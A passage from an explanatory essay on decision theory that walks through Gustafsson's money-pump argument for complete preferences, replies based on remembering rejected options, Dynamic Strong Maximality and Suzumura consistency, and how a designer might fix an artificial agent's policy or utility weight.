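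*There are no coherence theorems* credits this kind of money pump to Chang. Gustafsson accepts that it would not be a reliable way to exploit anyone, because the operator can refuse either offer without going against its preferences. The company might only succeed in replacing C with B. He therefore constructs a longer sequence that is meant to force the loss. It also uses C⁻⁻, which is slightly worse than C⁻, and B⁻, which is slightly worse than B. The operator starts with C and knows the whole sequence in advance:

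1. It can take C⁻ and stop, or go on.
2. It can take C⁻⁻ and stop, or go on.
3. It can take B and stop, or go on.
4. It chooses between keeping C and taking B⁻.

In Gustafsson's argument, the operator reasons backwards from the last step. At step 4, it might choose either policy, because it does not rank them. At step 3, going on could therefore lead to B⁻, which is worse than B, and could not lead to anything it prefers to B, so a cautious operator takes B. At step 2, the choice is then between C⁻⁻ and B, which it does not rank, so it might choose either. At step 1, going on could lead to C⁻⁻, which is worse than C⁻, and could not lead to anything it prefers to C⁻. So the operator takes C⁻, although it could have kept C by refusing every offer.

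### Remembering what was turned down

*There are no coherence theorems* replies that the operator can adopt a rule of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up C for B, it refuses C⁻. Refusing doesn't go against its preferences, because it never preferred C⁻ to B.

The rule also works against Gustafsson's longer sequence. An operator that has turned down B at step 3 will not take B⁻ at step 4, so it keeps C. After turning down C⁻ at step 1, it will not take C⁻⁻ at step 2 either. Refusing C⁻ can therefore lead only to B or C, so caution no longer gives the operator a reason to accept C⁻. The essay proves that the rule never requires an agent to act against a strict preference, provided its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can reason backwards.

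A simpler rule is to refuse every change that the operator doesn't positively prefer. This prevents the loss, but it can also rule out gains. If the company's second offer were an improved copy of C, the operator would miss it by refusing to go through B. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* uses a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality, which is meant to avoid both sure losses and missed sure gains. Under this rule, the agent chooses among whole plans instead of looking only at the next step.

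This extends a rule for single choices from *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Bradley, 2015). Bradley argues that rational preferences need not be complete or transitive, only Suzumura consistent. This means that if each option in a chain is at least as good as the next, the last is not better than the first. The operator that ignored small differences in clean air violates even this weaker condition, because it ranks B above D, D above C, and C above B.

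Gustafsson objects to letting earlier plans bind later choices. When the company offers C⁻ in exchange for B, C is no longer available whatever the operator does. He considers the lost chance to keep C a sunk cost, and finds it hard to see why it should count against C⁻ if the operator has no preference between C⁻ and B. The operator could avoid ending up with C⁻ by coming to prefer B to it, but that would fill the gap in its preferences, which supports the case for completeness.

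This objection is strongest if we judge each choice separately. It is weaker when a designer chooses a policy for the whole run in advance, as in most of the methods discussed so far. The designer would not choose a policy that accepts both offers, because one that refuses both is better at every weight. The agent then only has to carry out the chosen policy. We saw earlier that an SER agent may have to stick to a plan that it would reject if it started afresh. Sticking to the plan is easier for an agent with incomplete preferences, since it never has to choose something it likes less than the alternative.

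Gustafsson argues that rationality requires complete preferences, whereas *There are no coherence theorems* asks whether advanced artificial agents will in fact have them. For that question, it matters mainly whether such an agent could follow the rule. The essay also points out that Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so they lose support if his argument for completeness fails.

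A designer can also avoid the problem by choosing one weight from the range, say w = 0.4, and giving the agent that utility function. Neither sequence of offers can then exploit the agent, and it will never choose a policy when the operator prefers another available one. This is an example of Aumann's one-way utility function. But the agent will score B at 7 and C at 6.8 even though the operator has no preference between them, so the designer should tell the operator that the difference comes from the choice of weight.
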